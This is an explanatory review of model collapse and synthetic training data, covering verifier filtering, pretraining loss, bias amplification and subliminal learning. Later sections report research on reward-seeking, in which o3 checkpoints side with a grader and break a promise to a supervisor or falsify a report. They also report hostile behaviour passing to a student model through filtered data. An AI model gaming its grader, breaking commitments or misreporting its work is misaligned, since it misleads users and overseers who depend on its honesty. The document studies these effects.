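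With equal weights, the expected squared error settles after many rounds at 0.67 times the error from using only the human samples (*w* = 1). The best *w* is about 0.618, the inverse of the golden ratio, which lowers that multiple to 0.618 as well.

Generated data improves the estimate here because the previous model retains information from human data the developer no longer has. A developer who had kept all the human data would do much better, with an error of 0.1 after ten rounds that would still be falling. Weighting is therefore most useful when old human data is gone or unusable, for instance because a licence expired. As Turgeman and Tirer point out, the scheme also assumes perfect knowledge of which samples are human, and web data is not labelled that way.

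### What one outside data point can do

In May 2026, King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* announced that a single data point from the outside world could prevent model collapse "in all cases". The underlying paper, *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), is more cautious. It studied exponential families, a class of distributions that a fixed set of averages describes completely. Examples include the bell curve and the toss of a coin with an unknown chance of heads.

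In the coin example, a model estimates the chance of heads from a set of flips, generates new flips at that rate, and re-estimates. Eventually a batch comes out all heads or all tails. The estimate is then 100% or 0%, and the model can never produce the other side again. If every round includes one flip of the real coin, the model can always recover, because the real coin will eventually land on the missing side. This works however many generated flips there are, but it takes one real flip in every round, which is easy to miss in the phrase "a single data point".

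It also does very little for accuracy. Jangjoo and colleagues give a formula for where the estimate ends up in the long run. Under this formula, for a fair coin with one real flip per round and very large generated batches, every estimate between 0% and 100% is equally likely, so the model has not collapsed but its estimate is worthless. If the real chance of heads is 1%, the estimate spends about 85% of its time below 0.01%, so the model usually produces almost no heads.

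A language model can lose far more information than a single number. In one of the paper's examples, every possible outcome has a separate parameter, and an outcome that drops out of the generated data never returns by itself. An outside data point can restore only the outcome it contains. Similarly, a human-written document about church towers would not restore information about a disease that had dropped out of the generated data.

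Jangjoo and colleagues also found that a prior (a built-in assumption about plausible parameter values) can prevent collapse in some models without any outside data. It worked for their model of interacting magnets but failed for a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of random events. The researchers acknowledge that large neural networks have so many parameters that they work in a very different regime.

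### Whether deployed models are at risk

*Strong Model Collapse* (2025), by Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, presents the most pessimistic theory. According to the summary in *Context Collapse* (2026), generated data making up as little as 0.1% of a training set can stop a model from improving as the dataset grows. The effect can be worse in larger models, at least until they are big enough to fit their training data exactly.

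A simple average shows how so little data can matter. If 99.9% of measurements centre on 100 and 0.1% come from a faulty instrument that centres on 110, the average approaches 100.01, and adding measurements in the same proportions does not remove the error. In Turgeman and Tirer's theorem, even 99% generated data does not prevent convergence, but they refit the generator every round, so its errors shrink as the pool improves. In *Strong Model Collapse*, the fault in the generated data is fixed. A developer who keeps buying data from one unchanging model is closer to the case in *Strong Model Collapse*, though the lasting error may be too small to notice, as 0.01 may be in this example.

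In the position paper *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) identify eight definitions of model collapse in the literature, some of which conflict. For example, if a developer accumulates data but never adds human text, the error doesn't grow without limit, but it doesn't return to zero either. This counts as collapse under a strict definition but not under a looser one. Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that many prominent papers unrealistically assume that developers delete all their data after each model. Leading laboratories use more computing power, better data and larger datasets for each new model.

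The objection to mass deletion convincingly refutes the most dramatic forecasts. It is weaker against the slow loss of rare facts, which can continue under a fixed budget. The pessimistic view also persists. In August 2026, Xie and Hu wrote, without qualification, that in a loop between model and data "the model ultimately collapses".

Large pretraining experiments give more direct evidence. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They used a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to generate three kinds of text: web pages rewritten in clear encyclopedic prose, web pages rewritten as questions and answers, and new textbook chapters on topics from the web.

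Training on rewritten pages alone was no better than training on ordinary web text, but a mixture of one third rewritten pages and two thirds web text reached the same loss on held-out human text five to ten times faster when the data budget was large. A finer search put the best share of rewritten text at around 30%. Generated textbook chapters did worse. A one-third share beat web text alone only after about 20 billion tokens, and a two-thirds share was worse than web text alone. High shares of generated text also worked less well for larger models.

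These results show that generated data doesn't always do harm. They seem to contradict the CIFAR-10 experiment, where every generated image made the model worse, but the difference is most likely due to the source of the generated data. The diffusion model learned from its own output, which contained no information beyond the photographs it had already been trained on. Mistral had been trained on a lot of text that the new models had not, and the human documents it rewrote supplied more facts.

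Kang and colleagues tested only one round, however, so they could not detect errors that build up over several. Their human text was unfiltered web crawl, so part of the benefit may come from cleaning up bad pages, which a good filter might also do. Text generated by a Llama model with 70 billion parameters was no better than text from one with 8 billion.

*BeyondWeb* (2025) supports using rewritten text at a larger scale. Its method for generating pretraining data made training up to 7.7 times faster than open web data did, though the paper warns that there is "no silver bullet". The K2 models are a working example, with a great deal of such text in their training data.

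Some developers still avoid training models to imitate other models. Microsoft AI (2026) built its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 on the principle that capabilities should be "learned, not inherited" from another model. The company's stated reason is that imitated intelligence is harder to steer, so its decision is not evidence that generated data causes collapse.

### What falling pretraining loss shows

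In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so a lower value means better prediction. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the figures for METR, which evaluates AI models. The data covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times faster. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports a falling loss for Anthropic's models too.

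AI text spread across the web during these years and evidently did not stop pretraining from improving at either company, which is good evidence against a general collapse. It does not show that generated data caused the improvement, because computing power, training methods and the selection of human data also changed. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, attributes the jump mainly to two years of delayed research and unused computing power taking effect together. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the test sample is small and mentions a concern that the figures do not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens.

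Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate some of these causes by combining public datasets and training recipes from 2019 to 2025 in small models. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. Patel and Han did not test whether generated data can extend a dataset without harm, which they call "a crucial question to investigate".

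Some kinds of damage would also not show up in the loss. Average loss on code is weak evidence of how well a model knows minor treaties or rare diseases. If AI wrote part of the held-out code, a model could score better just by getting better at predicting AI-written code. Keisha and colleagues' model similarly kept predicting its own text well while it got worse at predicting human text. Pretraining loss also doesn't measure any effects of reinforcement learning.

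### Dates, provenance records and detectors

The most valuable precaution is to keep an untouched copy of human data with reliable dates. Text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 contains very little AI writing. The date an archive captured a page is better evidence than the date printed on it, because the owner may have rewritten the page since. Old text doesn't cover recent events, so a developer also needs new text from people known to have written it themselves. Shumailov and colleagues predicted that data from genuine human interactions would become more valuable for this reason.

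A provenance record for generated data should name the model and version, the prompt, the source document if there was one, and the date. Recording this at the moment of generation takalmost no effort, and nobody can reliably reconstruct it later. The record also lets developers undo mistakes. If a generator misunderstands algebra, for example, developers can't find the errors by searching for a phrase, but they can use the record to find and delete every document from that generator.

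Detectors are a fallback for text with no record of its origin. Suppose a detector catches 72% of AI text and wrongly flags 4.5% of human text, the rates that Visokay and colleagues reported for one detector on two different test sets. In a batch of 10,000 documents, 9,000 of them generated, filtering would remove 6,480 generated documents and 45 human ones. Of the 3,475 left, 2,520, or 73%, would still be generated. Even so, in Turgeman and Tirer's model, halving the error would take about 3.5 times as much data with the filter, compared with 32 times without it. The gain would be far smaller if only a minority of the batch were generated.

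The calculation assumes that the detector's mistakes are random, but this detector wrongly flags pages that mix English with another language far more often than pages only in English. Deleting everything it flags would remove a disproportionate amount of writing by bilingual people, and the next model would learn less from their writing. It is safer to give flagged documents a lower weight than to delete them, and to keep text from known human writers regardless of how the detector scores it.

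## Filtering generated data before training on it

Developers who deliberately generate training data need to sort it by quality. They already know its origin, which provenance records and detectors are used to identify. Usually, a model generates samples, a verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the developer trains the next model on the accepted samples. Filtering this way can make models improve over repeated retraining instead of getting worse, but over many rounds they also take on the verifier's mistakes.

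### Why a filter can help at all

A verifier can add information that a model's own output does not. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of equations correctly, and a program substitutes each answer back into its equation and discards the ones that don't fit. All the remaining solutions end in a right answer, so the next model trains on better examples than the first model's unfiltered output. The program shows only whether each answer is correct, but the model had no other source for that information.

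Most verifiers are less reliable than substitution into an equation. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, worked out the effect of an imperfect one on linear regression, a standard method for estimating how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome. The data follow the rule

y = x · θ* + ξ

If *y* is the monthly rent of a flat, *x* might list its floor area and age. Then θ* contains the true effects of each square metre and each year on the rent, and ξ is random noise. The developer estimates θ* from a small set of real flats, uses the estimate to generate rents for imaginary flats, and runs these rents through the verifier. The next estimate uses only the accepted rents, so this is the replace method with a filter added.

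The verifier has its own estimate, θc, and accepts a data point if

|y − x · θc| ≤ r‖x‖ + σc

The left side is the gap between the generated rent and the rent that θc would predict. The right side is the tolerance. A smaller *r* makes it stricter, ‖x‖ is the length of the vector *x*, and σc allows for ordinary noise. The distance between θc and θ* is the verifier's systematic error, which Yi and colleagues assume is at most *r*. The developer sees only the verifier's verdicts, not θc or *r*.

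Filtering reduces random error because it works against a bad first estimate. If that estimate happened to be too high, too many of the generated points will be high as well. The verifier then rejects more of them at the upper end than at the lower end, and the average of the rest is closer to θc. For a single quantity with a noise variance of 1, *n*₀ real samples and *n*₁ accepted samples, the expected squared error after one round is approximately

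m₁² + m₂²/n₀ + m₂/n₁

plus a correction that vanishes when the verifier is accurate. Here m₂ is the variance left after the filter has cut off the extremes, which is always between 0 and 1. The shift that the filter causes is m₁, and it is zero if the accepted range is centred on the truth. Without any retraining, the error is 1/*n*₀. An accurate verifier therefore helps whenever the developer generates enough samples, while a biased one helps only as long as the reduction in random error outweighs m₁².

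### Where repeated filtering ends

Over many rounds, the influence of the original data fades and the model's estimate approaches the verifier's estimate, θc, whether or not θc is correct. Yi and colleagues proved that, apart from sampling noise, each round shrinks the distance between the model's estimate and θc by at least a fixed factor. If the batches of accepted samples grow without limit, the noise disappears too, and the model's estimate converges on θc. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but does not change the final estimate. Even with a perfect verifier, the model needs several rounds, however many samples the developer generates, because each round removes only part of the first estimate's error.

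A simple example shows how the same verifier can first help and then harm. Suppose the heights in a population have a true mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. A developer measures 25 people, so the first estimate of the mean is typically off by 2 cm. In each round, a program generates a very large batch of heights around the current estimate, and the verifier accepts those between 153 and 193 cm, a range centred 3 cm above the true mean. The table gives the errors in centimetres, calculated from the bell curve with both ends cut off by the filter.

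| Round | Systematic error | Random error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (25 real measurements) | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| After very many rounds | 3.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |

The estimate is better than the real measurements alone for three rounds and worse from the fourth round on, even though the filter discards only about 6% of the heights in the first round. If the developer repeated the process with new groups of 25 people, the results would agree more closely with each other in later rounds, and the developer could mistake this for growing accuracy. A stricter verifier with the same midpoint, which accepts only heights from 163 to 183 cm, does harm in the first round, bringing the typical error to 2.2 cm.

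Many practical filters have only one limit, such as a maximum answer length, and these are worse in the long run. For the bell curve, Yi and colleagues proved that a filter with only an upper limit eventually pushes the average below any given level. Each round cuts off the top of the curve, which lowers the average a little. The decline slows as fewer samples reach the limit, but nothing in the filter raises the average again, so the developer needs either a lower limit as well or fresh human data in every round.

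### Handwritten digits and news summaries

Yi and colleagues also tested the cycle on a variational autoencoder, an image generator that learns to compress images into a few numbers and rebuild them. They started with only 500 real handwritten digits from MNIST. The verifier was a second network trained to tell real digits from generated ones. In each of 40 rounds, it scored the new images, and the team kept the highest-scoring 10% for each digit. Without that quota, most of the selected images would have been of the digits that are easiest to draw.

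The distance from real images, again measured by FID, fell quickly and then levelled off. The best filtered model reached an FID of 21.2, compared with 17.6 for the same type of generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without a filter, the images deteriorated severely.

The strongest verifier had trained on all 60,000 images, so the generator learned indirectly from real data it had never been trained on. Verifiers trained on fewer images gave smaller gains, and with weak verifiers, quality levelled off early or declined. Anyone who has the 60,000 images would do better to train on them directly. Filtering is more useful when someone else has the data, or when judging a sample is much easier than producing one.

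The team also estimated how well the model accounts for real test images, using the negative evidence lower bound, for which lower is again better. This measure improved for the first 10 to 15 rounds and then got worse, ending at about 111, compared with 92 for the generator trained on all the real images. The verifier favoured realistic digits and rejected too many of the variants that are hard to draw. FID kept improving over the same later rounds, so a developer who tracked only the quality that the verifier selects for would have missed the decline.

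For text, the team used SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, and first fine-tuned it on an eighth of XSUM, a collection of news articles with short human-written summaries. In each round, the model summarised the training articles, a program scored each summary by how many words it shared with the human-written one (a measure called ROUGE-1), and the team retrained the model on the highest-scoring eighth. Over 15 rounds, the score on test articles rose and then levelled off. Without the filter, it fluctuated around its starting value.

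This verifier could compare generated summaries with human ones, which developers who need generated summaries usually don't have. The experiment also used the same word count for both selection and testing. It is decent evidence that outside information makes the difference, but it can't show how an imperfect judge of language would affect a model in the long run.

### Weak verifiers and ideal ones

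Earlier theory was more optimistic about weak verifiers. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), by Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, treats generated data as examples with yes-or-no labels, some of which are wrong at random. In that setting, the result changes from complete failure to perfect accuracy at a sharp threshold.

A threshold appears because, with unlimited data, a learner can average out random mistakes as long as right labels outnumber wrong ones. If only 40 of every 100 generated labels are right, and a verifier keeps 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, 32 right labels and 24 wrong ones remain. That is enough, even though the verifier missed many of the errors.

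This works only when the mistakes are scattered, because 24 wrong labels about the same kind of case may outnumber the right labels for that kind. Feng and colleagues' claim that "verification is all you need" is therefore too strong for a verifier with systematic errors. *Escaping Collapse* (2025), by Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, avoids this problem because its analysis, according to Yi and colleagues, assumes a strong and reliable measure of quality. The model therefore has no verifier errors to learn.

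### Selecting what people like

People often keep an output because they like it, and there may be no right answer to compare it with. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024), by Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, analysed this kind of selection. With repeated retraining, the model converges on the outputs with the highest preference score, which maximises average satisfaction but eliminates variety.

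Even a weak preference can have a large effect over repeated rounds of selection and retraining. Suppose half of a model's landscape pictures show sunsets. People see random pairs of pictures and keep one from each pair. When only one of the two shows a sunset, they choose it 60% of the time. After one round of retraining on the chosen pictures, 55% of the model's output shows sunsets. After ten rounds the figure is 89%, and after twenty it is about 99%.

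Ferbach and colleagues assumed that people's preferences stay fixed. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), preferences change along with the model, as they might if people grew used to sunsets and began to expect them, so the selection has no fixed target. In both analyses, mixing real data into each round stabilises the loop. The later paper also provides a method for choosing which real data to add and how much.

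### Tests, proofs, people and AI checkers

For code, a developer can run tests. The result comes from executing the program, so it gives information that the model's own judgement doesn't. But tests cover only the inputs somebody thought to include, so a program can pass all of them and still fail on other inputs.

A formal proof can cover every input to a program. Someone states a property of the program in a mathematical language, a model writes a proof that the program has it, and a small program called a proof checker tests each step. The model doesn't need to be reliable, because the checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs there that had gone undetected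 for years.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that these proofs cover 239 small test programs built from the libraries. Each proof establishes that the program ends normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input under 64 megabytes. The proofs assume a simplified model of the processor and the operating system, and they do not rule out other kinds of bugs, such as a calendar library always returning the wrong date.

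A program can pass a proof checker even if the property it was checked against isn't the one anybody wanted. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in AI-written programs. They reproduced a published method in which a model writes code in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on 164 short programming problems. The checker accepted 99.1% of the samples, but 94.7% of those accepted stated no condition that the result had to meet, so the proof showed little more than that the program was well formed and would finish. Only 1.9% of the accepted samples referred to a separately written specification. The remaining 3.4% stated some other condition, which may or may not have been useful.

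Requiring a specification helps only if the specification is good. In one of the team's examples, the task is to find the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result be at least zero. A program that always returns 0 satisfies it, even for the list 5, 3, 7. The team's own system accepts only proofs that refer to a specification, but 11% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of problems and 15% on another. Faults in the tests or in the translation to the final programming language could explain some of these failures, but incomplete specifications are a likely cause. An easy precaution is to check whether the specification rejects answers known to be wrong.

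Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, put a person at this weak point. Their Google DeepMind system proved central security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof without supervision, but a person guided the writing of the specifications. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions, which people have to read and trust because no checker can verify them. That is a lot to read, but it is about 1/250 the length of the proofs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, also argue that specification becomes the bottleneck once proofs are easy to produce.

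People can tell whether a property is the one they wanted, and they can judge qualities that nobody has formalised. But they are slow and expensive, and a taste they share acts as a systematic error, as with the sunsets. AI checkers can assess the same broad range of qualities at a much lower cost, but they have measurable faults of their own and add little information when they make the same mistakes as the generator.

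### When the verdict becomes a reward

A judge's verdicts influence a model more when they also serve as rewards, and a judge related to the model can distort them. *Preference Leakage* (2025) examines language models judging "student" models trained on data that the judge or a related model wrote. Each judge favoured its own students. The effect was larger for smaller students and for certain types of question, and it was especially hard to detect where the judgement was subjective.

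This can mislead a developer who is choosing between generators. If models A and B each write a training set and model A judges the two students, A may rate the student trained on its own data higher because that student writes the way A does. The developer then generates more data with A. If A's judgments also set the rewards, training pushes the student even further towards A's habits, much as repeated filtering moves an estimate towards θc. Using a judge from an unrelated model family reduces the problem, as does using questions whose answers a program can check.

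A model can also learn to pursue a grader's approval instead of the intended goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to observe because the two kinds of model behave exactly alike as long as the grader rewards the right things. The team at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore changed what the model had learned about its grader. They generated thousands of documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts, in which the grader prefers one thing and users or OpenAI's leadership prefer the opposite. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy does what the grader prefers in its own documents, the model is following the grader over users or leadership.

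The team applied this method to four intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They began with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader, while their handling of conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed little. The rise was clear on some tests and weak or mixed on others, and the researchers do not know why.

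They then repeated the experiment with honesty in place of quotation marks. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could complete the task only by breaking that promise. A late version of the model broke it 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewards finished tasks and the leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time when the documents had those preferences swapped. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, produced the same pattern.

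The 87% is close to the late version's rate before it saw any of these documents, so they did not teach it to break promises. The other set of documents, in which the grader rewards honesty, got it to keep its promises. This suggests its honesty depended largely on what it had learned about the grader. The released o3 did receive safety training, so these percentages don't describe its behavior.

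More varied training tasks would not necessarily remove a model's tendency to follow its grader's preferences, because predicting the grader correctly earns high rewards on the new tasks as well. Flaws in the grader strengthen this tendency. Højmark and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, with a version that had undergone reinforcement learning to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferences was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the version trained to cheat. The team measured this shift on style choices unrelated to the cheating, so an exploitable flaw in one grader can affect how a model behaves on tasks where there is nothing to exploit.

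## Testing whether retraining makes social bias worse

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model trained on generated data may show "an amplified, caricatured version" of the social biases of the model that produced the data. In one recent study, a small language model did treat men and women less equally after training on its own output, but in another, most of the traits that researchers planted in a model stayed constant or faded. Developers therefore need to measure how retraining affects bias in their own system.

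### How a small imbalance grows

Suppose 70% of the engineers' biographies in a dataset describe men and 30% describe women. If a model learns these proportions exactly and generates a very large dataset by plain random sampling, about 30% of the new biographies will describe women. Similarly, Taori and Hashimoto found in *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) that how much a bias grows is closely linked to whether the model's outputs behave like samples from its training data.

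Common settings break this condition. At a temperature of 0.9, a model raises every probability to the power 1/0.9 and rescales the results. The odds in favour of men change as follows:

new odds = (old odds)^(1/0.9)

Odds of 70 men to 30 women (2.33) become 2.56, and the women's share falls from 30% to 28%. A filter can have a similar effect. If its developers tuned it mostly on men's biographies, it might accept 90% of the texts about men but only 80% of those about women, which would multiply the odds by 1.125 in every round.

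| Women's share of engineers' biographies | Start | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, no filter | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Temperature 0.9 | 30% | 28% | 19% | 8% |
| Unequal filter | 30% | 28% | 19% | 12% |
| Both | 30% | 26% | 10% | 1% |

The table assumes that each model trains only on its predecessor's accepted output and learns the proportions exactly. It also assumes that one word, such as the first pronoun, determines the person's gender, that the filter's acceptance rates stay constant, and that the batches are large enough to ignore chance. In small batches, a minority group can also lose its last examples by chance. Keeping human data would slow all of these changes.

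A group's share of the data is worth tracking, but a model can become less accurate about a group even when that share stays the same.

### Retraining on generated biographies

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) measured this kind of inaccuracy. They took 27,752 biographies, equally divided among 28 professions, from Bias in Bios, a collection of human-written professional biographies labelled by gender and occupation. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on these texts. The model then wrote new biographies in one of two ways. In seeded generation, it received the first 30 tokens of a real biography and wrote the rest, so roughly half of the text was still human-written. In few-shot generation, it received three real biographies as examples and wrote a complete new one for a given profession.

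The team also compared two ways of retraining, each over five rounds. In the continued runs, each round trained the latest model further on its own new output. In the restarted runs, the latest model also generated the data, but each round trained the same early version of the model on it.

For the main test, the model read 19,600 human-written biographies from outside the training set and chose between the correct profession and a fixed alternative, such as nurse or physician. The team subtracted the accuracy for women from the accuracy for men in each profession. They combined the 28 differences as a root mean square, so gaps in opposite directions do not cancel and large gaps count most. This gives the following gender gaps in percentage points:

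| Training data and method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – |
| Seeded, continued | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Few-shot, continued | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Seeded, restarted | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Few-shot, restarted | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

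All 20 measurements after training on generated data are higher than every measurement in the human-only control. This is the study's best evidence that the generated text widened the gap, because repeated training on human text did not widen it.

Some of the changes follow familiar stereotypes. In the seeded continued run, the model's advantage for male attorneys over female attorneys grew from 21 to 49 points. Its recognition rate for female nurses started 9 points above its rate for male nurses and was 43 points above by round five. The only mistake it could make with a male nurse was to label him a physician.

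Proskurina and colleagues also claim that bias grows before a model shows clear signs of declining overall. In the seeded continued run, perplexity improved from 16.1 to 10.6 over five rounds, while the score on SoFA, a separate test of how strongly stereotypes affect a model's predictions, rose from 0.51 to 1.02. But the team calculated perplexity on each round's own training data, so this measure can improve while the model gets worse.

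MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, is a better check on general ability, and the model's score on it fell from 42% to 32% in the same run. Most of this loss probably came from training so long on only biographies, because the human-only control lost almost as much. After four rounds, the control scored 34.6% and the seeded continued run scored 33.8%.

The claim about timing therefore rests mainly on the first round. By the end of that round, the gender gap had grown by 2.7 to 4.3 points in all four runs, while the MMLU score had fallen by at most 1.6 points. This is suggestive, but the study reports one run per setting and no error bars, and some of its figures fluctuate widely. For example, in the seeded continued run, the gap for people who work as models went from 21 points in favour of women in round four to 24 points in favour of men in round five.

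A gap can also shrink because the model gets worse for the group it used to favour. In the few-shot continued run, the gap rose to 18.8 and then returned almost to its starting value. Over the same five rounds, accuracy at recognising professions fell from 80% to 72%, and the MMLU score fell to 24.6%, about what guessing would give. Gaps for individual professions also moved in opposite directions, which the combined figure did not show. Between rounds two and five, the gap for attorneys fell from 44 points to almost zero, while the gap for teachers grew from 8 to 25.

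The other bias tests are less conclusive. The team reports no SoFA scores for the human-only control, and the initial training on human biographies had already raised the score from 0.43 to 0.51. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotypical of two sentences. In the seeded continued run, that share ended slightly lower than it started.

### Filters that have seen only one group

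Developers can keep all their old data and still lose small groups if they filter new data by too narrow a standard of quality. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, consider institutions such as hospitals that cannot pool their records. Each one generates extra records and keeps those that most resemble its own patients.

Qiao and colleagues built a mathematical model in which the data form a bell curve and every earlier batch stays in the pool. In each round, a filter accepts a fixed fraction of the new samples, those closest to a local ideal. The researchers proved that the pool's average moves to this ideal and its variance shrinks to zero. The original records remain but make up an ever smaller part of the pool.

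The variance eventually falls at least as fast as *t*^(−ψ), where *t* is the number of rounds and ψ is a positive number that can be larger for a stricter filter. If the variance followed this curve with ψ = 0.5, round 100 would have a tenth of the variance of round one. The proof assumes a single bell curve and a fixed ideal, so it cannot predict how fast a language model would lose a group.

As a partial remedy, the team proposes that several institutions compute a shared reference distribution, without exchanging raw records, and filter against it. This reduced the loss of variety in their experiments. A developer who cannot arrange this can at least run the filter on human-written text from each group and compare the acceptance rates.

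### Why the test labels must stay fixed

Older experiments with images show how a poor test can hide the damage. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained a series of classifiers, each on labels assigned by the one before. With images of coloured digits, accuracy on held-out original data fell by 10% to 15% over 40 generations, and the results for the two colour groups became less equal. But when each classifier was scored against its predecessor's labels, accuracy was close to 100% and fairness looked nearly perfect, because the classifiers were reproducing each other's mistakes.

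They also retrained the image generators on their own output. With CelebA, a set of face photographs, the minority gender group's share of the generated images eventually fell to 0%. It is hard to predict which group will remain. One generator of coloured digits eventually drew shapes that looked like an 8, so the class containing 8 took over, while the two colour groups stayed about equal.

Wyllie and colleagues tried to counter this by filling each training batch with equal numbers of samples from every combination of group and label, as far as the available samples allowed. This usually reduced unfairness, but it did not help classifiers trained on generated faces of seven racial groups, because the generator produced too few adequate images of six of them. Mixing in an equal amount of real data greatly slowed the decline.

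### Political slant and other traits

In a similar loop, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained GPT-2 on political documents it had written, and its political bias increased, according to the summary by Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. When Roe and colleagues tested other traits in newer models, they found that repeating the finetuning mostly caused no further change, hence "idempotent" in the title.

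The researchers gave each model one of seven traits, such as sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), contempt for humanity or a superstitious belief in luck. They then retrained each model on its own output and had GPT-4o-mini grade how strongly the trait showed, on a scale up to 100. They counted a run as showing growth if the score rose at least 15 points above its starting value in the fourth round or later.

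Of 270 runs in which models trained on their own documents, 12 met this standard. In chat training, belief in luck grew in some runs that started from 24 examples, but fell almost to zero when the team used 26. When they repeated one of the successful runs ten times with new random seeds, the growth never recurred, though for sycophancy it recurred in five of ten. Growth also tended to ruin the text, and one model eventually answered almost entirely in lucky emojis.

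The exception was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. In each round, the team trained the latest model to prefer its own answers to those of the original model. Traits then reliably grew stronger, and the text often remained coherent. The traits barely grew when every round started again from the original model.

Roe and colleagues attribute the difference to what the training rewards. Plain imitation copies the previous model with slight losses, whereas each round of preference training pushes the model further from the original. A developer who keeps updating a deployed model on user preferences therefore has more reason to worry about sycophancy than one who occasionally adds generated documents.

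This does not contradict the biography study, because Roe and colleagues planted conspicuous traits, used small datasets, did not count drifts of less than 15 points, and did not measure whether a model is equally accurate for men and women. Also, in the seeded restarted run with biographies, almost all of the increase in the gap came in the first round, and the gap mostly persisted after that.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

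Deleting every text that expresses a bias may not stop it from spreading, because a teacher model can pass a trait to a student model through data that appears to have nothing to do with the trait. This effect is called subliminal learning. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) announced it in *Subliminal Learning*, and *Nature* published the full study, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026).

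In one experiment, researchers instructed a copy of GPT-4.1 nano to prefer owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything else and fine-tuned a second copy, without the instruction, on the remaining numbers. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Fine-tuning on numbers from a copy without the instruction had no such effect.

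Harmful behaviour passed from teacher to student in the same way. The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which is known to make a model give hostile answers on other subjects. This model, acting as the teacher, then wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and the team removed wrong answers and anything that looked hostile. A student trained on the remaining solutions still gave harmful answers about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the controls.

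The effect requires the teacher and student to share a starting model, or to have starting models that behave very similarly. A theorem by Cloud and colleagues helps explain why. Suppose the teacher has moved a small step from the shared starting parameters, for example towards a preference for owls. If the student takes a small step towards imitating the teacher, on any data, it cannot move in the opposite direction, and except in a special case it moves partly in the same direction. Training on the teacher's numbers therefore gives the student some of the preference for owls. A student with different starting parameters would need different adjustments to produce the same numbers, and those adjustments have no particular connection with owls.

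A content filter cannot reliably remove such a signal, because it screens text by meaning and the signal is not in the meaning. When the team put the same number sequences into a model's prompt instead of training on them, no preference appeared. Generating the data with a model from an unrelated family is a better precaution than a stricter filter. But recursive training often uses the same starting model in every round, as the biography study did.

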